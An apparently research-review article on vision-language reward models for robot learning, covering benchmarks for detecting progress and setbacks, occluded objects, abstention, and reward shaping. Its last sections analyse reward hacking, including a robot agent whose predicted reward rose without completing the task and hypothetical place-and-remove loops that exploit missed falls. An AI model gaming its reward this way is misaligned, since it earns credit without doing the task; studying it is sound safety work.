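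The test set contains 2,831 human-checked episodes covering 14 kinds of robot. The two RoboReward models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, came first and fourth among 22 models and beat much larger general-purpose ones. However, neither kind of constructed failure contains a real setback, such as the apple reaching the bowl and rolling out again. A video with a new instruction still shows a competent movement towards some goal, and a shortened video only ends early.

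Robometer, by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, gives three outputs:

- a progress estimate for each frame, as a probability distribution over ten levels between 0 and 1;
- a probability for each frame that the task is complete;
- when it receives two videos, a preference for the one that better follows the instruction.

It builds on the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. The researchers inserted a special marker after each frame of the first video, and the network computes progress and success from these markers. Each marker has access only to its own frame and earlier ones, so the model can score an unfinished episode. The network computes the preference from one more marker, placed after both videos.

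The training set contains over a million episodes from 21 kinds of robot, plus videos of people. For successful demonstrations, the progress target is again t/T, the fraction of the video that has elapsed. Failed episodes have no such target, since nobody knows how far along each frame is. But they can still serve as the worse video in a preference pair, which is why preferences were added. Other pairs use a video of the wrong task or a partly reversed demonstration.

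The researchers tested the model on 976 episodes from three institutions that no model had trained on. Besides VOC, they measured Kendall's τ_a, which checks whether the final scores put failed, partly successful and successful episodes of the same task in the right order:

τ_a = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Robometer reached a VOC of 0.94 and a τ_a of 0.64, while the best scores from any RoboReward model were 0.88 and 0.50. With no ties, a τ_a of 0.64 means that 82 per cent of pairs are in the right order.

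An experiment that removed parts of the training is more revealing than the comparison between models.

| Training | VOC | τ_a | Average final score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress, preferences and failed episodes | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

τ_a doubled while VOC hardly changed. Anyone who chose between these three models by VOC would have thought them equivalent, although the first could barely separate success from failure. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also acknowledge that taking a few frames from a long video limits how well Robometer can retain a particular past event.

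### A benchmark in which credit can be lost

Testing whether a score tracks task progress or elapsed time requires videos in which the two diverge. Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K for this purpose, with 1,117 videos of five kinds of real robot attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the drops, retries and misplaced objects are genuine.

The researchers created the labels in three steps. They first divided each instruction into units, such as one book on the shelf, and wrote a rule for when each unit keeps its credit. Annotators then checked events that a model had proposed, added any it had missed, and marked the time of each completion, failed attempt and loss. Finally, a program applied the rules to the events to calculate a score over time. For example, an object that has to stay in place loses its credit when it falls, but a required action keeps its credit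 after the robot has moved on.

More history gives a model the information it needs to score a task correctly, but does not ensure that the score follows the task state. Suppose a robot shelves a book and then knocks it to the floor. A model that receives the whole video may keep giving credit for the earlier success, while one that receives only the last frame sees an empty shelf and could score it correctly. For "press red, then blue", however, the last frame is useless and the model needs the earlier ones.

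Liang and colleagues kept a second set of labels that adds credit for completed actions and never removes it. The two sets end at different values in 73 episodes, more than a third of the total. The labels that follow the task state fall at least once in more than half of the episodes.

The benchmark groups difficult cases into suites. One covers actions that have no effect, such as wiping a table without removing the stain. A second covers broken constraints, such as placing the right product in the wrong basket. A third covers lost achievements, and the last covers missing views, which lowered the scores of nearly every model.

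### How well do the models detect rises and falls?

The study covers 27 reward models. Nineteen are specialised for robots, seven are general-purpose vision-language models, and one, Jev 1.14, returns probabilities over fixed answers. For every one-second step on which the label changes, the main test checks whether the model's score moves in the same direction. An unchanged score counts as a miss.

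For falls, precision is the share of predicted falls that are real, and recall is the share of real falls that the model predicts. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for rises and falls. All figures in the table are out of 100.

| Model and query | Rise precision | Rise recall | Fall precision | Fall recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pair | 92.9 | 92.0 | 32.6 | 35.5 | 63.2 |
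| GPT-6.1 Sol, sequence | 96.9 | 59.8 | 73.6 | 24.4 | 55.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, pair | 92.5 | 90.0 | 26.4 | 33.1 | 60.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, sequence | 94.8 | 84.9 | 69.7 | 23.7 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, pair | 93.1 | 89.6 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sequence | 96.0 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 19.6 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, GVL | 92.8 | 73.0 | 16.7 | 42.2 | 52.8 |
| VLAC-Cut | 92.2 | 91.6 | 27.6 | 26.8 | 59.6 |
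| Robometer | 91.6 | 87.1 | 18.1 | 26.3 | 55.4 |
| RoboReward | 93.7 | 26.3 | 20.9 | 4.4 | 24.1 |
| Always "rising" | 90.2 | 100 | none | 0 | 47.4 |

The last row shows a program that always answers "rising". It is right 90.2 per cent of the time because only 1,702 of the 17,381 steps are falls. The most accurate model in the study, GPT-6.1 Sol with pair queries, is right 86.5 per cent of the time. To beat the constant answer on accuracy, a model must be right about more than half of the falls it predicts, but two in every three that GPT-6.1 Sol predicts in this setup are false.

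The high precision for rises is also less impressive than it looks, because guessing would give about 90. Macro-F1 is fairer, since always answering "rise" gets an F1 of 94.9 for rises but 0 for falls. Even so, that constant answer beats half of the 18 specialised single-camera models on macro-F1.

No model detects falls reliably, but their errors differ. RoboReward leaves its grade unchanged on 73 per cent of the steps, because its five grades are too coarse to reflect most one-second changes. It is meant to grade whole episodes, but Liang and colleagues ran it on longer and longer parts of each video, which is well outside its intended use. Most of the other specialised models fluctuate too much, and the median one predicts a fall on a quarter of the steps where the task is advancing. With sequence queries, the general-purpose models predict falls too rarely, on fewer than 4 per cent of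 steps. Size made little difference, with Macro-F1 changing by at most 2.7 points between smaller and larger models in the same family.

The labels make the test harsher because the program grants temporary credit during an attempt and takes it back if the attempt fails. This accounts for about half of all the falls in the labels. A cautious model that gives no credit until a step is complete shows neither the rise nor the fall, so it is marked wrong on both.

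### Does the whole video help?

Pair queries show the model two neighbouring frames and sequence queries show it the whole video, so comparing them comes close to directly testing whether the whole video solves the problem. All seven general-purpose models had higher precision but lower recall on falls with sequence queries. GPT-6.1 Sol found roughly 600 of the falls with pair queries but raised about 1,250 false alarms. With the whole video, it found about 415 and raised about 150 false alarms.

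So the extra context seems to remove many mistakes, but also some correct detections. However, the answer format changes too. A pair query forces a choice, while a sequence query lets the models repeat the previous number, which they do on 16 to 61 per cent of steps, depending on the model.

Jev 1.14's results suggest that this second difference matters. Its score for a sequence is an average over the probabilities of five completion levels, so it varies almost continuously and rarely stays the same. Of the eight models that Liang and colleagues queried in both ways, it is the only one whose precision and recall on falls both improved with the whole video. The others may miss falls because they round their scores, in which case asking for finer scores could recover some of them.

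In the order test with Gemini 3.8 Flash, GVL, which shuffles the frames, found more than twice as many falls as the ordinary sequence query, but only one in six of its predicted falls was real. Ordered frames were much better for ranking finished episodes, with a τ_a of 0.60 compared with 0.27 for shuffled frames. The prompts also differ, and the sequence prompt warns the model not to assume that later frames show more progress. Still, the steadily rising scores that Ma and colleagues found for ordered frames in 2024 are no longer a sufficient reason to shuffle.

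### Which setbacks do the scores reflect?

Models respond more clearly to lost achievements than to most other setbacks. Robometer lowered its score on 55 per cent of them, compared with 26 per cent of all falls. All seven general-purpose models, in both query styles, and 15 of the 18 specialised single-camera models predicted a fall on a larger share of lost achievements than of steps overall. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to 66 lost achievements from seven episodes. RoboReward detected none of them, and VLAC-Cut, the best specialised single-camera model at detecting falls in general, detected 15 per cent.

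In one episode, a robot has to put books back on a shelf. After three failed attempts it gets one into place, and then it knocks the shelf off the table. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores of nine models. Five scores dropped almost to zero when the shelf fell, but Flora-Rewarder's stayed near 0.5, and those of VLAC-Cut and PRIMO-R1 ended higher than before the accident.

Wrong placements are harder to detect than drops or failed releases. The general-purpose models predicted a fall in score much more often than usual after a drop or failed release, but only slightly more often than usual after a wrong placement. With sequence queries, they caught at most 6 per cent of wrong placements. In one video, the robot releases a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5's score rises to full completion. A drop looks like a mistake in almost any task, but a neat placement in the wrong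 basket looks like success unless the model compares it with the instruction, and a longer video doesn't ensure that it will.

Another test supports this reading. Liang and colleagues took moments when one part of a task was complete but the whole was not, and scored the same video under a narrow instruction and the full one. The score should be higher under the narrow instruction. With sequence queries, it was higher in 68 to 90 per cent of cases for the general-purpose models, but in only 39 per cent for VLAC-Cut and 29 to 38 per cent for the Robo-Dopamine models. The scores from VLAC-Cut and Robo-Dopamine therefore depend little on what the robot was supposed to do.

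Elapsed time also has some influence on the scores. In the 131 episodes that contain a setback or end incomplete, the scores of 17 of the 27 models usually correlated more strongly with time than with the task state. This was true of Robometer in 75 per cent of these episodes and of GPT-6.1 Sol in 39 per cent. The typical difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05, so these models' scores do not simply track time. VOC would do little to reveal the problem, since RoboReward and Robometer have respectable VOCs of 0.81 and 0.83 on this benchmark.

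### Final scores

The results are much better when the model only judges the finished episode. For each of 28 tasks on which some attempts got further than others, Liang and colleagues picked the attempt with the highest final score from the model. With GPT-6.1 Sol and sequence queries, this was the most complete attempt 85 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a random choice. For Jev 1.14 and Flora-Rewarder, the figure was 75 per cent.

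Final scores also work for filtering data. The top tenth of episodes by Robometer's scores were all full successes, and the top tenth by RoboReward's were 93 per cent successes, compared with 47 per cent in a random selection. RoboReward therefore selects episodes well, although it has the lowest F1 for falls of all the specialised models.

The strongest models also seldom give high scores to failures in the difficult suites. Among 34 failed episodes with an ineffective action or a broken constraint, GPT-6.1 Sol gave only 6 per cent a final score as high as that of a typical success on the same task. Robometer did so for 9 per cent and Flora-Rewarder for 3 per cent. VLAC-Cut did so for 50 per cent, although it is the specialised single-camera model that detects falls best.

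## What happens when the decisive object or fact is out of sight?

A model that receives the whole video still has only what the camera recorded. The decisive fact may appear in an earlier frame, follow only from a series of events, or appear in no frame at all. How much a better memory helps depends on the case.

### Three kinds of hidden information

| Hidden fact | Robot example | Game example | Can memory supply it? |
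|---|---|---|---|
| An object seen earlier and now covered or behind the agent | A robot puts a lid on a pot with a potato inside | An agent passes a cow, then faces the other way | Yes, if the object stays where it was |
| A fact that leaves little or no trace in the image | A button toggles a pump in another room and springs back | The number of planks in the agent's inventory | Sometimes, if the camera showed every event that changed the fact |
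| A fact that this camera never showed | A wrist camera misses a bottle opener going into a drawer | Another player filled a chest before the episode began | No |

Object permanence means treating an object that is out of sight as still existing where it was last seen. One earlier frame is enough for the potato. The cow is harder because it can walk away, so the last sighting becomes less reliable over time.

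The pump is a different problem. Each press switches it on or off, so a model needs the starting state and a correct record of every press. Suppose the model misses each press with probability q, independently of the others. After n presses, the probability that it has the right state is

P = ½ · (1 + (1 − 2q)^n)

because an even number of misses cancels out. With q = 0.1 and five presses, P is only about 0.66. An inventory count is similarly fragile, since missing one plank throws off the later totals. With the potato, by contrast, only the last placement matters.

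The wrist camera's video looks the same whether the robot put the opener in the drawer or dropped it just out of view. As with identical windows, the model must give both attempts the same score, even if it retains the whole video. The camera matters here as well as the task. The front camera recorded the opener going in, so a model using that video only has to retain this and infer that the opener is still in the closed drawer.

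### The shell game

In the shell game, a ball goes under one of several identical cups, the cups change places, and the viewer has to say where the ball is. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, built the benchmark VET-Bench from 50 videos of this game and 50 similar ones with face-down playing cards. Each video has three objects and five two-second swaps. No single frame shows the answer, so a model has to follow the movement. Guessing scores 33 per cent, and every existing model they tested scored close to that, including Gemini 3 Pro at 34 per cent.

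Gemini 3 Pro scored 80 per cent on the full Perception Test, an older benchmark that includes filmed cup games, but Liu and Lee found that many of the cup-game clips used transparent or distinctive cups. On the 65 clips with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap, the model scored 31 per cent.

Most models answered almost perfectly when the cups stayed still. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which often described swaps that had never happened when asked where the ball ended up, although they could say almost perfectly where it started. A single swap reduced accuracy sharply, so simple object permanence was not the main difficulty. Even with two cups, models did not do significantly better than guessing. The two-cup game has the same structure as the pump, because the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

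Newer models do much better on short shell games if they write out their reasoning first. The table gives accuracies in per cent from *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The games come from another benchmark, MET-Bench, which shows each swap as a separate image.

| Model | Cups, 5 swaps | Cards, 5 swaps | Shells, 10 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps | Shells, 50 swaps |
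|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, direct answer | 32 | 38 | 36.4 | 42 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 96 | 100 | 97.6 | 34 | 40 |
| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 30 | 26 | 34 | 32 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 84 | 92 | 99 | 78 | 97 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the game | 100 | 100 | 91.6 | 37 | 38 |
| RecurrentVLM | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 91 | 99 |

Direct answers fail because each swap has to be applied to the result of the previous one. A network that answers immediately must apply all the swaps within a fixed number of layers, while written reasoning lets it record the ball's position and continue from there. Liu and Lee prove that, if a widely held conjecture is true, such a network can't track five or more identical objects through arbitrarily long videos without intermediate steps. With fewer objects, shortcuts may exist.

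Ye and colleagues observed the limit directly in the Qwen model they had trained. For every two swaps, the ball's position became readable about one attention layer deeper, until no layers were left after about ten swaps.

RecurrentVLM feeds the earlier outputs of each attention layer back into the same layer as the video proceeds. This keeps the latest state but loses older detail. On the Perception Test, RecurrentVLM was 3 points better than the ordinary model at recognising states but 7.7 points worse at putting events in order. As a reward model, it would probably be better at judging whether a cup stays in a drawer than whether an agent pressed a red button and then a blue one.

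Both studies test question answering, and neither trains an agent on the answers. Their results still matter for rewards because many reward models, including Robometer, return a score without first writing out any reasoning. Written reasoning would also increase the compute needed to score every training step, since Claude Opus 5.5 generated an average of 984 tokens per VET-Bench video.

However, robots seldom have to track identical cups. Liu and Lee point out that the problem is much easier when the cups look different, because a model can find the right one again by its appearance. Rows of matching drawers or chests are a more realistic difficulty.

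### Other tests of object permanence

Models also do worse than people on tests with other kinds of occlusion, where one thing hides another. In *IntPhys 2* (2025), a model has to distinguish possible from impossible events, including violations of object permanence. Most models scored at chance (50 per cent), while people were almost perfect. *Beyond the Visible* (2025) tested how well 22 models perceive occlusion. On its harder tasks, the best model scored 50.0 per cent and people scored 84.8 per cent, with chance at 25 per cent.

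Both sets of results are more than a year old, so current models may do better. However, *TOC-Bench* (2026) tested whether video models can track an object's identity when it disappears and reappears, and found that they still do far worse than people.

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) used partly masked videos, so that viewers had to combine evidence across frames. The answer options for these videos included "Cannot determine from the video". On one set of questions, people answered 95 per cent correctly with the original videos and 92 per cent with the masked ones. On a measure of how well correct answers remain correct under masking, people scored 97 per cent and the models at most 35. Like the shell game, these four benchmarks test answers or judgements about a scene, not rewards.

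Models that predict or generate video have similar trouble with hidden objects. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) examined V-JEPA 2, a model that predicts how a video will continue. In one version of the model, the estimated probability that a newly hidden object was still present fell from 0.92 to 0.00 between the first and second 0.27-second steps after it disappeared. The same model's video encoder kept the contents of a closed box readable for 3.5 seconds, so the predictor was not using information that the encoder had retained.

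*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) tested video generators. In one task, three balls pass behind a barrier and must come out in the same order, with the same colours. At least one generator produced an exit that did not fit the balls' earlier paths. In another task, a screen moves across three objects. When the screen moved away, Seedance 2.5 made all three appear suddenly from an empty area. These tasks test prediction and generation, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models.

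### The same attempt from a better and a worse view

The robot benchmark of Liang and colleagues tests the effect on rewards more directly. Its annotators rated the evidence for judging the task as sufficient in 715 of the 1,117 videos, partial in 374 and insufficient in 28. The researchers matched 347 of the partial or insufficient videos with a sufficient view of the same attempt and scored both against the same labels, so only the camera differed.

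Of the 26 models, 24 had a lower macro-F1 from the poorer view. The table gives some of these scores, out of 100. RynnValue estimates the seconds left until the task is complete, and SOLE-R1 writes a rationale with each progress score.

| Model | Sufficient view | Poorer view | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnValue, 8 billion parameters | 57.0 | 44.1 | −12.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna, sequence | 46.6 | 33.7 | −12.9 |
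| GPT-6.1 Sol, sequence | 55.9 | 49.1 | −6.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, sequence | 61.8 | 55.7 | −6.1 |
| Robometer | 58.2 | 52.7 | −5.5 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 55.1 | 51.1 | −4.0 |
| SOLE-R1 | 49.4 | 49.8 | +0.4 |

Most of these drops are moderate, but all but six of the poorer views still showed part of the evidence. The drop on a single attempt can be large. In one successful attempt, the wrist camera missed the placement of the object, and most of the models shown gave far less final credit than they did from the front view. A robot trained on the wrist view would earn less reward for doing the task correctly than one trained on the front view.

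In a separate test, Liang and colleagues used 22 views that showed nothing relevant to the task. With pair queries, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress on 55 to 99 per cent of the steps. Pair queries left little room for any other result, because they have no option for "cannot tell". With sequence queries, the general-purpose models gave almost constant scores. This is a more sensible response to an uninformative view, but the benchmark counted it as wrong because the task was advancing out of sight.

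Flora-Rewarder, VLAC-Cut and SOLE-R1 rated 60 to 66 per cent of these steps as progress, although their output format does not force a choice between up and down. Guessing "progress" is usually right, since progress rose on 182 of the 194 steps, but using that guess as a reward means rewarding the agent for the passing of time.

### When extra cameras help

A second camera can show what the first one missed, if the model can combine the two views. When Liang and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol three synchronised views in each pair query, its Macro-F1 rose from 63.5 with the main view alone to 72.7, and its F1 for falls rose from 34.8 to 51.4. The three views together also beat a majority vote over three separate queries by 4.8 points, so the improvement did not come only from asking three times. With sequence queries, however, the majority vote did better than the joint input for all four general-purpose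 models tested.

Robo-Dopamine and SOLE-R1 have separate inputs for different cameras. On videos from three cameras, the four versions of Robo-Dopamine gained 7.2 to 10.1 points from the extra views, and SOLE-R1 gained 4.8. All five models did better with a poor main view plus the other two cameras than with a sufficient view alone. Part of Robo-Dopamine's gain arises because, in the single-camera test, the researchers filled the inputs for different cameras with copies of one image.

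Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into a single picture, did not improve. Swapping the main camera changed the models' predicted directions more often than rerunning the same input did. Adding cameras therefore works best with a model built to use them, and even then the result depends on which camera is the main one.

### "Cannot tell" as an answer

None of the models in the benchmark could abstain by reporting that a view was insufficient. If the opener may or may not be in the closed drawer, a score of 0 would mean that the robot has achieved nothing, and a score of 50 could mean either that the task is half done or that the model cannot tell. The annotators could abstain by leaving an effect unresolved when no camera could establish it, and the researchers excluded those effects from the scoring.

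*ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can answer N/A when asked to estimate progress on a task, and introduces Progress-Bench, a test with 3,325 images from 240 robot demonstrations. For each image, the model receives a demonstration of the task as either key frames or written steps, each labelled with a progress percentage. It must then estimate the progress in a single new image, or answer N/A if the image doesn't fit the demonstration. The correct percentages come from interpolating between the steps.

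The researchers trained ProgressLM, a model with 3 billion parameters, to find the step of the demonstration closest to the image and then judge whether the image shows an earlier or later moment than that step. They compared it with general-purpose models, the best of which was GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. The table covers images for which an answer exists. "Order" is the rank correlation between estimated and correct progress, multiplied by 100. "False N/A" is the percentage of these images that the model wrongly declined to score.

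| Model | Error, key frames | Order, key frames | False N/A, key frames | Error, text | Order, text | False N/A, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.9 | 89.4 | 1.3 | 23.6 | 55.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 20.2 | 80.7 | 0.3 | 25.1 | 51.9 | 7.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 35.2 | 56.7 | 37.1 | 26.5 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| ProgressLM | 13.8 | 90.1 | 8.5 | 21.2 | 63.9 | 5.6 |

Order was much worse with written steps than with key frames, and one of the tasks helps explain why. In that task, the robot handles the lid of a pot both before and after it moves a pumpkin from the pot to a plate. The two written steps about the lid are similar, so the model has to work out where the pumpkin should be from the steps in between, whereas key frames show this directly.

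Zhang, Qian and colleagues created cases without an answer by changing the object named in the written steps, or by editing the image so that the key object had a different colour, became another object or disappeared. People checked the edited images and kept 23.5 per cent. Most models still gave a percentage for the unanswerable cases, while ProgressLM consistently identified them as unanswerable. InternVL3.5-38B also detected many of them, but rejected more than a third of the answerable images.

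An N/A from ProgressLM therefore means that the image does not match the demonstration, which is different from a missing view, as Liang and colleagues also note. If the demonstration ends with a closed drawer and the new image also shows one, the two match and N/A does not apply, even if the opener never went in. An edited image with the object removed is a different case because it contradicts the demonstration, although it may look like a case of hidden information.

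ProgressLM can also answer N/A when the image contains enough evidence. With key frames, it wrongly rejected 0.1 per cent of answerable images taken from the demonstration's viewpoint, but 11.7 per cent of those taken from a different one.

### What a training loop could do with an abstention

Letting a reward model abstain would create a practical problem for the learning algorithm. The return is a sum, so leaving out the reward at one step is the same as setting it to zero, and what zero means depends on the reward scheme. If rewards run from 0 to 1 for progress, zero is the worst possible reward. If they measure change, as Robo-Dopamine's hops do, zero means that nothing happened. If the agent loses a point at every step until the task is done, zero is the best reward available.

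Suppose a robot earns 0.6 per step while it holds the opener in front of the camera, and the reward model abstains once the opener is in the closed drawer. With 20 steps left and no discounting, holding the opener in view earns 12 points. If each abstention counts as zero, finishing the task at once earns nothing, so the robot would learn to keep the opener in view.

Repeating the last score avoids this penalty. This assumes object permanence, which is reasonable when the robot's own arm blocks the camera for a second. But the agent then keeps its score whatever happens out of sight, and it may learn to exploit that.

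The program could instead give the expected reward. If 70 per cent of attempts that end with a closed drawer are successful, it would give every such attempt a reward of 0.7. This is correct on average at first, but it gives the robot no reason to put the opener inside, because an empty closed drawer gets the same reward. The 70 per cent figure also goes out of date as the robot's behaviour changes.

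Another option is to discard the attempt, much as Wang and colleagues discard image pairs for which their model has no preference. This keeps the doubtful judgement out of training. However, when a robot succeeds in putting an object away, the object tends to be out of sight, while after a failure it is often still visible, so the robot would learn mostly from its failures.

The other choice is to look for more evidence, for example by consulting a second camera, having the robot reopen the drawer or asking a person. In a game, the program may be able to read the answer from the game's internal state. Suppose a wrong judgement costs 1 and looking costs c. If the model assigns probability p to success, choosing the likelier outcome has an expected cost of min(p, 1 − p), so looking is worthwhile when

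min(p, 1 − p) > c

With c = 0.1, a model that is 70 per cent sure should look, and one that is 95 per cent sure should not. This rule works only if the model becomes less confident when the view gets worse. Liang and colleagues mention two reward models that represent uncertainty, WARP-RM and RARM, but report that neither has been tested against what the camera shows.

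## How do agents exploit what the reward model misses?

A test of a reward model counts its errors on recorded attempts, but training a policy on the model's scores changes what the agent attempts. The learning algorithm makes any behaviour that earned a high reward more likely, whether or not the score was correct. If one odd movement in a thousand earns a high score by mistake, the policy will make that movement more often, and an error that was rare in the test can turn up in most episodes. The agent needs no knowledge of the reward model, because trial and error over thousands of episodes amounts to a search for behaviour that scores well.

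*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. A general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-8B, received five frames spread over the episode so far and answered 1 if the task was complete and 0 if not. On clips cut from three expert demonstrations, it answered 1 for 5.3 per cent of the unfinished clips but only 0.6 per cent of the finished ones, so an unfinished clip was about nine times as likely to earn a reward as a finished one. When the researchers trained an agent on these answers, querying the model at every step, the predicted reward rose but the robot never completed the task.

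These errors were misperceptions, so giving the model more earlier frames would not have corrected them. The model often labeled an attempt successful when the gripper had only picked an object up, even though the latest frame was enough to show that the nut was not on the peg.

Error rates measured on one policy don't carry over to a policy trained against the reward model. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot policies, notes that the statistical guarantees of some failure detectors hold for a frozen policy but weaken once researchers train the policy against the detector. According to the survey, language-model researchers have a scaling law for how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before true performance falls, but roboticists have barely studied the question. Most robustness figures come from the reward models' own developers.

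### Three ways to pay for a placed book

The reward an agent gains from a scoring error also depends on how the program turns scores into rewards. Suppose a robot has to put a book on a shelf in a 200-step episode, and the book reaches the shelf at the end of step 10. The robot can leave it there, or it can take the book off ten steps later and start again, completing ten cycles of placing and removing in the episode. An accurate score is 1 while the book is on the shelf and 0 otherwise.

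The table gives the undiscounted return under three payment rules. In the last column, the reward model registers every placement and misses every removal.

| What the program pays | Place the book once | Ten cycles, every change registered | Ten cycles, no removal registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score at every step | 190 | 100 | 190 |
| The difference between successive scores | 1 | 0 | 1 |
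| The sum of separate pair judgments | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Rewarding the robot with the score at every step gives it no reason to loop, but it encourages lingering. This is fine if the book is on the shelf, but the robot may linger in a state that only looks close to success. For example, the robot might be able to lean the book against the edge of the shelf after 10 steps, which looks nearly finished and scores 0.8, while placing it properly takes 60 steps and earns nothing on the way. Over a 200-step episode, leaning earns 190 × 0.8 = 152 points and placing earns 140. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gap widens to about 62 against 41 because the score for leaning arrives sooner. The Minecraft agent that stared at the sky instead of hunting chickens was collecting this kind of reward.

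Rewarding the change in score at each step removes the advantage. The intermediate scores cancel, as in MineCLIP's DELTA formula, so the return is the last score minus the first. Leaning the book now earns 0.8 once, less than the 1 point for placing it. A loop earns nothing if the score falls back to where it started. If the book ends up on the floor and the score stays at 1, the robot keeps one undeserved point, but further cycles add nothing.

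### Potential-based shaping

With discounting, the rewards from the plain difference do not cancel exactly over a cycle. The agent gains a point for placing the book before it loses one for removing it, so at γ = 0.99 a cycle that leaves the book on the shelf for ten steps has a net return of 1 − 0.99^10, or about 0.10, discounted to the moment of placement. Repeating the cycle earns less than leaving the book in place but more than doing nothing.

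Ng, Harada and Russell found the exact correction in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They began with a task that already has a reward and asked which extra rewards a designer can add to speed up learning without changing which policies are best. The extra reward for a step from state s to state s′ must have the form

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum is

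F_0 + γ F_1 + … + γ^(T−1) F_(T−1) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If the book starts and ends off the shelf, both potentials are 0 and the loop earns no extra reward. Extra rewards of any other form can change the best policy in some environments. According to Liang and colleagues, one standard use of a progress estimate is as the potential Φ.

The theorem that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy requires the potential of a final state to count as zero. The shaping rewards then sum to −Φ(s_0) whatever the robot does, so they favour no policy over another, and some other reward has to define success. A designer who has only the vision-language model must let its final score count. The theorem then no longer applies, and any error in how the model scores the final window is also an error in the goal the robot is trained on.

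The cancellation also requires each moment to have the same score in both differences that include it. If the program queries the model again for each difference, the same frame might score 0.7 in one query and 0.6 in the next. The leftover 0.1 stays in the return, and such discrepancies can add up.

### When the rise counts and the fall does not

Separate pair judgments have no shared number to cancel. The reward model can judge the placement to be progress and the removal to be no change, and nothing in the arithmetic forces the two answers to agree. If the model registers a placement with probability p and a removal with probability q, and an unregistered change earns 0, the average profit per cycle is

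p − q

Suppose the model detects a placement with probability p = 0.9 and a removal with probability q = 0.4. Each cycle then earns 0.5 on average, so ten cycles earn 5 points, against 0.9 for a robot that places the book once and leaves it. The loop is ahead after two cycles. Discounting at 0.99 reduces the totals to about 2.3 and 0.8, so the loop still earns more. If the model must answer either +1 or −1, a missed removal earns a point instead of nothing, and the average gain rises to 1 per cycle, ignoring steps on which nothing changes. These numbers are invented, but the strongest general-purpose models in the benchmark of Liang and colleagues showed a similar asymmetry, registering about nine in ten rises from pair queries and little more than a third of falls.

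Training can make this worse. If the misses were random, no policy could do better than 0.5 per cycle. But if the model reliably misses removals that happen behind the robot's arm, a policy can learn to remove the book that way and earn the full 0.9. The cause of that miss is a missing view. If the model misses a removal because it is so slow that no two neighbouring frames show a clear change, the cause is missing time. If the model misses a quick removal in full view, the cause is misperception.

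Some designs limit the reward an agent can get from a loop. Tan and colleagues scale their hops so that the running progress estimate can't exceed 1, which caps that reward if the agent is rewarded only for changes in the estimate. DECKARD's rule of rewarding only new maxima also limits repeated rewards, though it never deducts reward already given. The loop is so far a prediction from arithmetic. The training experiments described below don't test it, because they give a score as reward at every step or once per episode.

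### SOLE-R1 as the only source of reward

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, tested a reward model under demanding conditions. The robot starts with a random policy and learns from the model's score alone, with no demonstrations, success signal or tuning for the task. At step t the model's input is

x_t = [g, o_0, o_(t−K+1), …, o_t, p_(t−1)]

where g is the instruction, o_0 the first frame, the next K frames are the most recent ones, and p_(t−1) is the model's own previous estimate. In the prompt for robot training, this means a composite picture of the first, previous and current moments, each from an external camera and a wrist camera. The model writes a few sentences about what has changed and what remains, then gives a progress number from −100 to 100.

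The previous estimate is the model's only record of what happened between the first frame and the window. It is a single number, and it passes into the next query whether it is right or wrong. The researchers sometimes left it out during training so that the model would depend on it less. They clipped and scaled the progress score and gave it to the agent as a reward at every step. They also tried potential-based shaping but found the plain score sufficient.

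SOLE-R1 is Qwen3-VL-8B with further training. Its progress data consist of 1.2 million written reasoning examples from 41,000 robot videos, and the researchers deliberately included bad attempts. In simulation, they interrupted expert demonstrations with random actions, after which the robot either failed or recovered. The simulator calculated the correct progress from the distances between gripper, object and goal. Real videos lack these distances, so the researchers labelled progress by elapsed time and reversed short stretches to create apparent setbacks. General examples about spatial relations and changes between images brought the total to 4 million. The model first learned to reproduce the examples, then practised estimating progress through reinforcement learning, with larger rewards for more accurate estimates.

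The 40 test tasks, which included opening drawers, turning taps and picking up cans, came from four simulation suites and a real robot arm. Agents trained on SOLE-R1's rewards reached at least 50 per cent success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Robometer, RoboReward and the earlier model ReWiND passed 40 per cent on four tasks from one suite, and specialised models without written reasoning stayed near zero elsewhere.

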